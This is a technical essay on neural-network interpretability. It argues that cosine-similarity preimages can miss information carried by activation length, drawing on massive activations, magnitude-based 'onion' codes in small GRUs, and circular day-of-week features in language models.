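*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) notes that, because of layer normalization, attention in models like GPT-2 depends mainly on the direction of the whole vector. But normalization preserves a subspace's share of the vector's length, and a short calculation shows how much that share can matter.

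Newer models such as Llama use a simple form of normalization, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write as

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries in h. Now split h into two perpendicular parts: s, which lies in the subspace, and r, which is everything else. If s has length a and r has length b, then ‖h‖ = √(a² + b²), and normalization turns s into

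√d · s / √(a² + b²)

With q = a/b, the length of this vector is

√d · q / √(1 + q²)

Making the whole activation ten times longer leaves q unchanged, and the next block receives the same input because normalization removes the total length and keeps the proportions. Making only s ten times longer multiplies q by ten and changes the next block's input.

Suppose the rest of the activation has length 60. If the subspace activation has length 10, it accounts for 0.16 of the total length after normalization. At length 50 it accounts for 0.64, so an attention head that reads along the shared direction receives a signal almost four times as strong. The rest of the activation falls from 0.99 to 0.77 of the total length, and would fall to 0.03 if the subspace activation had length 2,000. (These fractions don't add up to 1, but their squares do.)

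A change of length in one subspace is therefore a change of direction in the full space. In the example, increasing the length from 10 to 50 turns the full vector by about 30°, although the similarity within the subspace stays at exactly 1. This would have little effect on a search in the full space, because the two full vectors have a similarity of 0.86.

GPT-2's normalization differs slightly. It first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, which removes the vector's component along the direction where all entries are equal. After dividing, it also applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Neither step removes the relative length of the vector's component in a typical subspace.

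### From narrow cones to massive activations

Long before NDM, researchers knew that activations tend to share a direction. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the similarity between the activations of random words in different sentences. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth and almost 1 in the last. Ethayarajh proposed subtracting this baseline from any similarity before interpreting it.

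An average similarity of 0.6 can come from a single subspace. Each subspace counts in proportion to its share of the activation's squared length, so if one subspace holds 60% of the squared length and always points the same way, the full similarity will be about 0.6 even when everything else is unrelated. Timkey and van Schijndel found an extreme case in XLNet, another language model, where a single entry of the activation accounted for more than 99% of the average similarity in the tenth and eleventh layers.

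They also separated two easily confused effects. An entry with a large, constant value raises all similarities, but which pairs are more alike than others still depends on the rest of the vector. An entry that averages zero but varies widely can determine which pairs count as similar without raising the average similarity. The dominant entries in GPT-2's last layer had both effects. Subspace 9 also has a constant part and a varying part, since the direction of its activations hardly changes but their length does.

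Timkey and van Schijndel found that the average similarity between first tokens of texts was above 0.99 from the second to the eleventh layer of GPT-2, compared with 0.623 for tokens in other positions. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) later studied the very large values behind this kind of behavior. They define "massive activations" as single entries of a vector that are larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median entry. In a typical example from LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 entries qualified, and the largest was about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the starting token.

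Subspace 9 probably contains GPT-2's massive activations, although Huang and Hahn do not mention them. Software for studying GPT-2 often places the end-of-sequence token at the start of each text, which would explain why that token's activation has a length of about 2,000. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports GPT-2's massive activations in entries 447, 378 and 138, with values around 3,000. Huang and Hahn's figures for the unrotated activations after the fifth layer fit this well. The block of 96 entries from 352 to 447, which includes entries 378 and 447, holds about 70% of the total variance. One token in 500 with a length of 2,000 would produce that much variance, and their database has roughly one text per 500 tokens.

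This would explain the extreme length at one special token, but not the lengths between 10 and 50 at ordinary tokens. Massive activations may be distinct from entries that are fairly large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 entries of the second kind in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first identifying extremely large activations in GPT-2, but many of their measurements concern ordinary tokens.

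### Constants that neither preimages nor patching can detect

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what massive activations do by changing them in one early layer of LLaMA2-7B. Setting four of them to zero reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75% and ruined the model's predictions of ordinary text. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The model depends on these values but not on their small variations, so they act as a constant that it adds to its computation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes this effect in attention, where the tokens with massive activations contribute almost the same vector to every position that attends to them.

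A constant like this carries no information about the input, so an empty preimage correctly describes what it encodes, but it would be wrong to infer that the model doesn't need it. Patching from another input wouldn't reveal the need either, because it would replace the constant with the same constant. This weakens any conclusion from the tenth-layer subspace that shares the pattern of subspace 9. That subspace holds 18% of the variance, but patching it in the test with starting years lowered the probability of valid years by only 1.2 percentage points. The two sentences in that test differ only in the year, so the subspace may have contained nearly the same thing in both.

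Removing a constant completely is a better test, but the result can depend on where it is removed. Timkey and van Schijndel removed dominant entries from GPT-2 with little effect on its predictions, but they did this by setting each entry's learned scale and offset to zero. The model applies these after dividing the vector by its overall size, so the large entries still reduced all the others. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* instead replaced the three massive entries with either zero or a typical value between all the layers, and prediction errors increased in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. It used only eight text sequences, and replacing entries between all the layers is much more drastic than changing them in one layer.

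Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks. These blocks write huge values into a few entries of the residual stream, where they stay until a late block cancels them. In each of the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced these values when placed at the start of a text. Normalization then makes the vectors for these tokens nearly identical, because the huge entries account for almost all of each vector's length. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single entry in the input to such a block controls whether the massive values appear.

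Changing a model's normalization can make massive activations much smaller. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, normalizing each block's output as well as its input reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520, with slightly better predictions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) instead added a separate, protected channel for the answer to models with 160 and 290 million parameters, but the massive values reappeared inside that channel. Subspaces like number 9 may therefore be common in models with GPT-2's type of normalization and rare in others, though nobody has used NDM to compare them.

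### Testing the remedies on four activations

We can try the usual remedies for a shared direction on a small example. Suppose a two-dimensional subspace contains equal numbers of four activations: (10, 2), (10, −2), (50, 2) and (50, −2). The first coordinate is the length along the shared direction, and the second is a small deviation to one side or the other. Later layers could be using either coordinate.

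| Treatment | Similarity of (10, 2) and (50, 2), which differ in length | Similarity of (10, 2) and (10, −2), which differ in side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Subtracting the mean | −0.98 | 0.98 |
| Standardizing | 0 | 0 |
| Standardizing after adding two activations of (2000, 0) per thousand | 0.91 | −0.87 |

Without any treatment, all four kinds match one another at a threshold of 0.85, as in subspace 9. Subtracting the baseline similarity would not separate them because it lowers every score by the same amount.

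Subtracting the mean, (30, 0), makes short and long activations point in opposite directions. A preimage would now show the difference in length but not the difference in side, because the first coordinate still varies ten times as much as the second. Timkey and van Schijndel found this problem in real activations. Subtracting the mean brought similarities closer to human judgments of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries varied too much. Subtracting the mean also treats it as a meaningful origin, although it depends on which texts are in the database. Directions also become unreliable close to the mean. For example, (31, 0) and (29, 0) are almost the same activation, but they point in opposite directions after subtraction.

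Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, this gives length and side equal weight and separates all four kinds. It assumes that a coordinate's importance is unrelated to how much it varies, so if the second coordinate were only noise, standardizing would give the noise as much weight as the length. It is also sensitive to outliers. Adding two very long activations per thousand, like those at the end-of-sequence token, increases the standard deviation of the first coordinate from 20 to about 90. The preimages then show the difference in side instead of the difference in length. Because a few special tokens can change which property a reader finds, it makes sense to leave them out of the mean and standard deviation.

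Standardizing also depends on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in an NDM subspace. NDM's training objective depends only on distances within each subspace, and rotating the axes inside a subspace doesn't change those distances. If the axes in the example were turned by 45°, both coordinates would vary equally, and standardizing would do no more than subtracting the mean. Whitening the subspace avoids this problem because it accounts for correlations between coordinates, but it also gives every direction equal weight.

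A more drastic remedy, called all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and removes the directions with the most variance. Here it would delete the first coordinate and leave only the side. This is useful if the dominant direction is a nuisance, but in the ninth-layer subspace it might delete the signal the model uses. It was generally effective in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, but it did not significantly improve the last layer of GPT-2, no matter how many directions were removed. Standardizing worked best overall. However, they judged the remedies by how well the results matched human ratings of word similarity, which is little evidence of how well the remedies would work in a subspace that may control attention.

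These treatments can also change which inputs appear most similar. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compared similarity rankings before and after standardizing. For LLaMA2, the rank correlation was between 0.93 and 0.96 on three sets of sentences but only 0.65 on a fourth. A reading that appears only after standardizing needs separate evidence that the model uses it, such as a patching test.

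The simplest remedy is to report length beside similarity. In the example, a reader could see one of the two differences from the lengths, about 10 and 50, but could not tell the side. This works only if the information lies in the length and the reader can work out what the long or short activations have in common. Huang and Hahn's only findings about subspace 9 came from looking at lengths. They could also have searched by normalized Euclidean distance, which limits length. With a threshold of 0.4, a query of length 50 would match lengths from 30 to 70 and exclude those near 10. The preimage would no longer be the whole database, though it might still be hard to interpret.

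Cosine similarity is sometimes used because it ignores length. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) compared several methods for finding features in MLP blocks. For each feature, they generated five sentences that express its concept and five neutral ones, and took the highest similarity between the feature and any token in each sentence. The score was the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages. Because each method found different features, each was tested on different sentences, whose activations might differ in length. If the activations for the concept sentences were five times as long as those for the neutral sentences, but at the same angles to the feature, dot products would give a ratio of 5 and cosine similarities would give 1. In this comparison, the factor of 5 would be an error that makes the methods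 look different. In subspace 9, the longest ordinary activations are five times as long as the shortest, and cosine similarity removes that difference too.

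## A recurrent network that stores tokens by magnitude

Huang and Hahn concede that the linear representation hypothesis may sometimes be false, citing one paper, *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies small networks that memorize short sequences. The smallest ones store a token along the same direction at every position and encode the position in the size of the token's vector. Later tokens have much smaller vectors, yet the network still decodes them correctly. This is a problem for the usual argument for thresholds, that a detail which barely changes an activation probably has little effect.

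### The network and the task

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector, the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the hidden state h at each step t as follows:

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

Here the network computes the new content u_t from the current token and the previous state. The update gate z_t contains a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network replaces an entry with new content where the gate is 1 and keeps the old entry where the gate is 0. To choose an output token, the network multiplies the state by a matrix and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

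In the task, the network reads up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols, followed by a marker, and must then repeat the tokens in order. Each token it outputs becomes its next input. The network cannot look back at earlier tokens, so its hidden state has to store the whole sequence.

Csordás and colleagues generated a million training sequences and trained five networks at each of six hidden-state sizes, from 48 to 1,024 entries. On new sequences, the networks with 48 entries repeated 95% without error, and those with 64 entries repeated 97% without error. The larger networks made almost no mistakes.

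### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

Csordás and colleagues tested the obvious hypothesis, that each position has its own linear subspace. They trained a rotation of the hidden state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to one position or to none, then patched the resulting subspaces. Suppose the network should output "b d a c". Input A has the right tokens in the second and fourth positions and random ones elsewhere, and input B has the right tokens in the first and third. If the hypothesis holds, copying the subspaces for the first and third positions from B's hidden state into A's should make the network output "b d a c".

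This worked in the largest networks and failed completely in the smallest. The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighboring tokens. Pairs suit a network that receives its own output as input, since after producing "d" it can find the stored pair that begins with "d" and produce the second token. When a token occurs twice, the network needs another mechanism as well. This hypothesis explained the medium-sized networks but not the smallest.

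Csordás and colleagues call the third hypothesis an onion representation, in which the network stores tokens on top of one another at different scales and removes them one by one. The table gives the share of interventions that produced the intended sequence.

| Entries in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
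| A subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The paper's introduction lists size 128 among the networks with a subspace for each position, but its score is only 0.01. The description fits the networks with 512 or more entries. The rows also differ in difficulty, because the test for single positions replaced about half of the tokens at once, while the other two replaced one token at a time. This might explain some of the difference at size 256, but hardly scores of 0.00 against 0.83 and 0.87.

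### How closing gates turn position into size

Csordás and colleagues formed the onion hypothesis after looking at the gates. In a network with 1,024 entries, the gates for different entries closed abruptly at different positions, so each group of entries kept the token it held when its gates closed. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together.

A simplified calculation shows what gradual closing does. If the new content u_t depended only on the current token, then the token at position j would contribute to the final state with weight

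w_j = z_j (1 − z_{j+1}) (1 − z_{j+2}) … (1 − z_L)

where L is the length of the sequence. With gates of 1, 0.29 and 0.10 at three positions, the weights are about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, so each token is stored at about 0.4 times the scale of the one before. If the gate stayed at 0.5 throughout, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the last token would be the largest. The gates have to close for the first token to come out first.

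The network first outputs the token with the largest contribution to its state. It then receives that token as its next input and subtracts it from the state. The next token is now the largest, and the process repeats. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that works this way, with a fixed factor of 0.4 between successive tokens, and it repeated every validation sequence correctly in all five training runs. They chose a factor below 0.5 so that each token outweighs all the later ones together. With 0.4, the later tokens add up to at most 0.67 times the current one.

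The onion intervention uses the same idea to replace one token in a trained network's final state:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old),  with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b

The vectors e_new and e_old represent the new and old tokens, and s_j is the scale for position j. Csordás and colleagues learned the token vectors and the parameters g, γ, β and b from data, without changing the network. The token vectors are the same for every position, so only the scale indicates where the replacement belongs. When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which kept the scale from shrinking exponentially, accuracy fell to 21%.

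### What a cosine preimage would report

Csordás and colleagues did not compute preimages, but a made-up example shows what would happen. Suppose there are two tokens, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the network stores the second token of a sequence at 0.1 times the scale of the first. The sequence AB then gives the state (1, 0.1), and AA gives (1.1, 0). Their cosine similarity is

cos = (1 × 1.1) / (√1.01 × 1.1) = 0.995

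| Sequence | State | Similarity to AB | State after removing the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | (1, 0.1) | 1 | (0, 0.1) |
| AA | (1.1, 0) | 0.995 | (0.1, 0) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) | 0.20 | (0.1, 0) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) | 0.10 | (0, 0.1) |

At any threshold up to 0.99, the preimage of AB contains both AB and AA, so a reader would conclude that the state encodes the first token but not the second. However, the network can subtract A, which leaves (0, 0.1) for AB and (0.1, 0) for AA. These vectors are perpendicular, so the network can distinguish them.

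The reading is correct but leaves out half of what the network stores. Results like this look the most convincing, because the matches are very close and agree perfectly on one property. In the addition model, tiny differences between activations at the plus sign had practically no effect on the answer, but here an equally small difference determines the next output. The size of a difference alone therefore doesn't show whether it affects the output. Swapping the states of two matches would show that it does here, because the network would then output the other sequence.

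Cosine similarity fails here in two ways. First, the second token changes the direction of the final state by about 6°, so only a strict threshold would detect it. Under Huang and colleagues' normalized Euclidean distance, AB and AA are 0.14 apart, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate them and one of 0.4 would not. A third token at a scale of 0.01 would go undetected at either threshold. Second, cosine similarity ignores length, which matters during output. Once the network has removed A from AB, the remaining state (0, 0.1) points in the same direction as (0, 1), the state for B alone in first position. Their similarity is 1, even though B was second in one sequence and first in the other.

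With a slower decay, the reading may not even identify the first token. If three tokens have scales of 1, 0.4 and 0.16, then ABB gives (1, 0.56) and BAA gives (0.56, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.853, so they match at a threshold of 0.85 even though they differ in every position.

The two-token example also shows why a linear probe would fail. All four states lie on a straight line in the order AA, AB, BA, BB, so the second token alternates between A and B, and no single threshold can separate the two. In the trained networks with 64 entries, a linear probe recovered the whole sequence at once 1% of the time, and a nonlinear probe did so 4% of the time. A probe that decoded and removed one token at a time, using learned scales, reached 97%.

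### How strong the evidence is

The onion intervention also works in large networks, where each position has its own subspace, and this weakens its success as evidence for storage by magnitude. Csordás and colleagues explain that all their networks begin with open gates and close them in order. The intervention learns a separate decay for each entry of the state, and many entries with different decays can together approximate gates that close abruptly.

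Separate decays also make it likely that the trained networks store position partly in direction, not purely as magnitude. If one entry is multiplied by 0.4 per position and another by 0.6, the vector (1, 1) becomes (0.4, 0.6), which has a slightly different direction. The networks still worked in bf16, a common 16-bit format whose neighboring values just above 1 are about 0.008 apart. At a decay of 0.4, the ninth token would have a scale of only 0.0007, too small to be represented alongside the first token in a single entry. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network combines several redundant entries.

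The better evidence combines three results in the small networks: the onion intervention succeeds, the linear ones fail, and the gates close together. Csordás and colleagues also checked whether the linear interventions fail only because the search for subspaces doesn't work at such small sizes. They used networks that received no feedback during output and so could not peel off tokens. At size 64, these networks solved the task, subspaces for pairs scored 0.95, and the onion intervention scored only 0.41. So the search can find linear codes at this size, and the onion intervention doesn't succeed on everything. The check is less useful at size 48, where subspaces for pairs scored only 0.18 and the network without feedback had trouble with the task.

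These extra networks also help explain when onions form. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and a small state can't hold a clearly separate direction for each, but an onion needs only 30 directions. Feedback also matters. Without it, networks with 128 entries gave each position its own subspace and scored 1.00, while networks of the same size with feedback scored 0.01. Training seems to favor the onion when the state is small and the network reliably receives its own output.

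### Can the linear representation hypothesis absorb it?

Defenders of the hypothesis had considered codes like this before anyone found one. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a way to pack two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

The brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is 0.352. The first decimal place gives a coarse version of x and the rest gives y, similar to how an onion representation stores different tokens at different scales. Elhage and colleagues doubted that networks would use such codes widely, because they expected the codes to be inefficient. They also thought researchers could treat the directions involved as ordinary linear features and work out the packing like any other computation. They expected serious difficulty only if a network did complex computation without unpacking the code first.

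This is a reasonable answer for the GRU, which outputs one token at a time through a linear readout, so "the next token to output" is a linear feature at every output step. The answer helps less with a preimage, which a researcher takes from a single state before the GRU outputs any tokens.

A month before the GRU paper appeared, Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, gave a more precise definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A representation is linear if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Features may have more than one dimension. Olah wrote that if representations were not linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for many questions. An ideal onion meets the first condition, since AB is A plus 0.1 times B, but it fails the second, because shrinking a token's vector moves the token to a later position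 instead of reducing its intensity.

Another defense is that researchers may have picked the wrong features. In a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes told black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, according to Lee and colleagues. Olah suggested that the model might represent different features linearly. Neel Nanda then found that probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. This was a real success because the prediction could have failed. Nobody has proposed a similar set of features for the onion that would make all the positions readable at once.

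Without such a proposal, redefining features makes the hypothesis harder to test. In the discussion below his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith said that people often rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one feature, at one place in one model, on one set of data. Stated that way, it is false for token position in the small GRUs and true in the large ones.

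### Magnitude in transformers

The survey by Lee and colleagues, from September 2026, lists onion representations in GRUs only. They may be less common in transformers, partly because attention can go back to any earlier token, so a transformer doesn't have to squeeze a sequence into one vector. As Csordás and colleagues point out, onions also allow access only in order or in reverse order, while the layers of a language model often need several properties of a text at once. But language models have to represent an enormous number of features in a fairly small residual stream. Csordás and colleagues think this pressure could produce similar codes, though they did not test it.

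Magnitude carried little content in the broadest recent test, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026), which covered seven transformers with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment on full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the lengths alone. Rescaling made almost no difference, and probes trained only on lengths did little better than chance.

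Length still affected the models' predictions. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly toward a concept, also making them up to 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of up to 1.8. The extra length barely changed the effect on the concept. These results support using cosine similarity for such concepts, but they don't rule out onion representations. Rescaling (1, 0.1) to length 1 keeps the ratio between the two tokens' magnitudes, so the second token is still there, and a linear probe would miss it with or without rescaling.

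Other work gives length a larger role. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports evidence that length reflects how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical tree. It presents this as a working hypothesis for models with standard layer normalization, and the hypothesis may not hold for Llama, which uses a simpler kind. If the hypothesis is right, length in those standard models carries information of its own, which a cosine preimage would miss. *The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (2026) instead interprets length as confidence, which is closer to the usual idea of a feature's strength.

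The length of a whole activation can matter despite normalization, because each block adds its output to the unnormalized vector, and the same output turns a longer vector less. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns a vector of length 50 by about 11° and one of length 100 by about 6°.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) also offers some indirect evidence of features that a single linear step can't find. It introduces a sparse autoencoder that finds the direction that best fits an activation, subtracts it, and repeats the search on what remains. Given the state (1, 0.1) and a dictionary containing A and B, it would find A with strength 1 and then B with strength 0.1. In four vision models, it reconstructed activations better than standard sparse autoencoders with a similar number of active features. Costa and colleagues take this as a sign that it may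 find features the others can't. But a step-by-step search may also be better at separating ordinary linear features that overlap, so better reconstruction doesn't show that the models use magnitude codes.

### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are more likely to have onion representations. Like GRUs, they compress all earlier input into a state of fixed size, and Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly to learn about these models. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes a gate in Mamba that depends on the current token. A high gate value nearly resets the state in favor of the new token, while a low value preserves the existing state. In the later Mamba-2, according to *LaTIM* (2025), the decay at each step is a single number times the identity matrix, so the entries it acts on shrink together, much as in the small GRUs.

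Copying is also difficult for these models. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) describes it as a simple task on which they fall far behind transformers, because they must store a long sequence in a fixed-size state and then decode it. The paper also considers copying in reverse order, which would suit an onion particularly well because a state that shrinks at every step leaves the newest token largest.

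These papers don't test for magnitude codes. A direct test would be to train small Mamba models on the repeat task and apply both the linear and the onion interventions to their states.

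## Days, months and positions that lie on curves

In the small GRUs, the same direction represented a token at every position. In contrast, some features in language models have a different direction for each value, with neighboring values in nearby directions. If the days of the week lie in order around a circle, Wednesday's direction is partly aligned with those of Tuesday and Thursday, so a cosine threshold has to set a boundary somewhere along the circle.

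### Finding circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, starting from directions learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few directions at a time, so it will cover a circle with many directions, and neighboring ones will be similar. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt each activation from one group at a time, and plotted the results.

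In GPT-2, one group contained the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, another contained the months, and a third contained the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Clear shapes like these were rare. Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 groups by how likely they were to be truly multi-dimensional. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, but the researchers could not interpret many of the other high-ranking groups.

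A feature is called "irreducible" if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two simpler parts, a and b, that are either statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent parts of a location, and dog breeds could be parts that are never active together. A circle can't be split in either way. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are not independent. For most points on the circle, both coordinates are nonzero, so they are active together.

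Huang and Hahn compare their groups of mutually exclusive features to irreducible features. The comparison is loose, because mutually exclusive features that each have their own axis, like the dog breeds, are reducible by this definition. It fits better when a network represents a group in fewer dimensions than the group has members.

### Moving the model to another day

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but correctly answered only 8 and 10, so having them isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

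For the two larger models, they found a plane in which the activations for the starting days lay on a circle. They then moved an activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

They also moved the activation in Mistral 7B to points inside and outside the circle. The answer depended mostly on the angle, as a cosine reading requires, provided the angle is measured from the circle's center.

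The circle from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. After interventions at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.58 with the fitted circle and 2.01 with the autoencoder's. When Engels and colleagues applied the same two circles at layer 6, the autoencoder's gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost no effect. A circle that works in several layers is less likely to be an accident of fitting.

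These interventions show that the circle can carry the information about the day. They are weaker evidence of how the model normally computes the answer, because averaging everything else removes any other source of that information. A later paper by Feucht and colleagues argues that Llama solves such problems with base-10 addition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites it as an example of a model that has a circle but does not compute with it.

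### What a threshold of 0.85 does to a circle

If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle centered on the origin, adjacent days are 360°/7, or about 51°, apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. At a threshold of 0.85, each day's preimage therefore contains only that day. Twelve months spaced the same way are 30° apart, with a similarity of 0.87, so the preimage of March also contains February and April. A threshold of 0.88 would separate them. A threshold of 0.85 includes directions within about 32° of the query, so it can separate up to eleven evenly spaced values but not twelve.

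Now move the circle away from the origin, perpendicular to its plane, by k times its radius. Two points separated by an angle θ around the circle then have a similarity of

cos = (cos θ + k²) / (1 + k²)

The table compares a centered circle with one that is shifted by twice its radius (k = 2).

| Steps from the query | Days, centered | Days, shifted | Months, centered | Months, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
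| 1 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Values in the preimage at 0.85 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

After the shift, adjacent days match each other. The preimage of Saturday contains Friday, Saturday and Sunday, which a reader might label "the weekend", but the preimage of Sunday contains Saturday, Sunday and Monday, which doesn't suggest that label. The days are as distinct as before, and a later layer could still distinguish them using only their components in the plane of the circle.

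At a cosine-similarity threshold of 0.85, adjacent days start to match once the shift exceeds 1.23 times the radius. Beyond about 3.4 times the radius, every day matches every other, so the preimage shows only that the text mentions a day.

Such shifts are realistic because all seven days share the property of being days of the week, and a component for that property would move the whole circle in one direction. Engels and colleagues found that the main direction of variation in their groups was usually intensity, which also determined the circle's radius, so they suggest thinking of the shape as a cone. If the tip of the cone is at the origin, each day is a ray along its side. A shift of twice the radius corresponds to a cone whose sides are about 27° from its axis. Subtracting the mean would re-center an ideal circle.

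### Seven days or a continuous week

The calculation treats the days as seven separate points, but a circle also includes the positions between them. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for a day moved toward the previous day when the text included "very early" and toward the next day when it included "very late". They took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

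Gupta and colleagues found similar movements in Llama-3.1-8B, but the largest for any clock time was 6.3°, while adjacent days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activations by similar amounts. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

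A preimage would not show the movement along the circle anyway, because an angle of 6.3° gives a cosine similarity of 0.994, which is above even the 0.99 threshold.

Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. With prompts ranging from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the activations stayed near the direction of one day or the other and moved toward the center as the uncertainty grew. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the center. Cosine similarity measured from the center doesn't capture this difference, so a preimage would group activations from prompts where the day is definitely Monday with those where it is only possibly Monday.

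Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a matching circle in Llama's output behavior. In that work, moving activations along the circle in a late layer changed the model's predictions smoothly. When Gupta and colleagues did this in the second layer, the predictions changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven states arranged in a circle.

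The absence of natural examples between the days strongly supports this view. The steps are weaker evidence, because part of the effect comes from the scores for the day names themselves, and Gupta and colleagues say researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity. Days are also discrete, so the result may not carry over to something continuous like color.

In ordinary text, mentions of the same day can be too scattered to all pass a similarity threshold. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts ending in the name of a day. In the plane of the circle, mentions of the same day typically lay 0.65 radii from their average position, while adjacent days were only 0.90 radii apart. A mention displaced by 0.65 radii at right angles to the direction of its day's average has a cosine similarity of 0.84 to that average, just below a threshold of 0.85.

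Most of this spread came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues showed this by ending the same excerpt with each day in turn and subtracting the average of the seven activations. The spread fell to 0.23 radii, and seven clear clusters appeared. Subtracting a single mean for the whole database would not have this effect, because the shift differs from text to text. The correction requires knowing which words to swap in, so it is a way to check a reading one already has.

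### Position in GPT-2 as a range

In the GPT-2 Small position subspace from the earlier example with the word "a", the values have no gaps between them. When Huang and Hahn raised the threshold from 0.85 to 0.99, the matches came from a much narrower range of positions. They suggest that the remaining spread may come from imperfect training of the rotation matrix, or from the model having partly lost the exact position by this layer.

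A cosine similarity threshold of 0.99 allows about 8° on either side of the query instead of 32°, so the range should be about four times narrower if the direction turns at a constant rate as the position increases. The real curve may not do so, so this is only a rough guide.

A reading of a continuous variable should therefore be a range. With centered, well-separated days, every threshold between 0.62 and 1 gives the same preimage, so "Wednesday" is a complete description. For positions, each increase in the threshold removes a few more matches, so there is no natural set to choose. "Position 118" is too precise for a preimage that also contains positions 110 and 125, and "an early position" loses information. Other readers can check a reading such as "positions 105 to 131 at a threshold of 0.85" (invented numbers) because it includes both the range and the threshold.

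The range also needs to come from the matches, not only from the query. Huang and Hahn's labels of 117, 118 and 119 differ by one because the three chosen words are next to each other. The words' preimages probably overlap almost completely at 0.85. If so, the labels don't show that the subspace can distinguish position 117 from 118.

### When similarity measures distance along a curve

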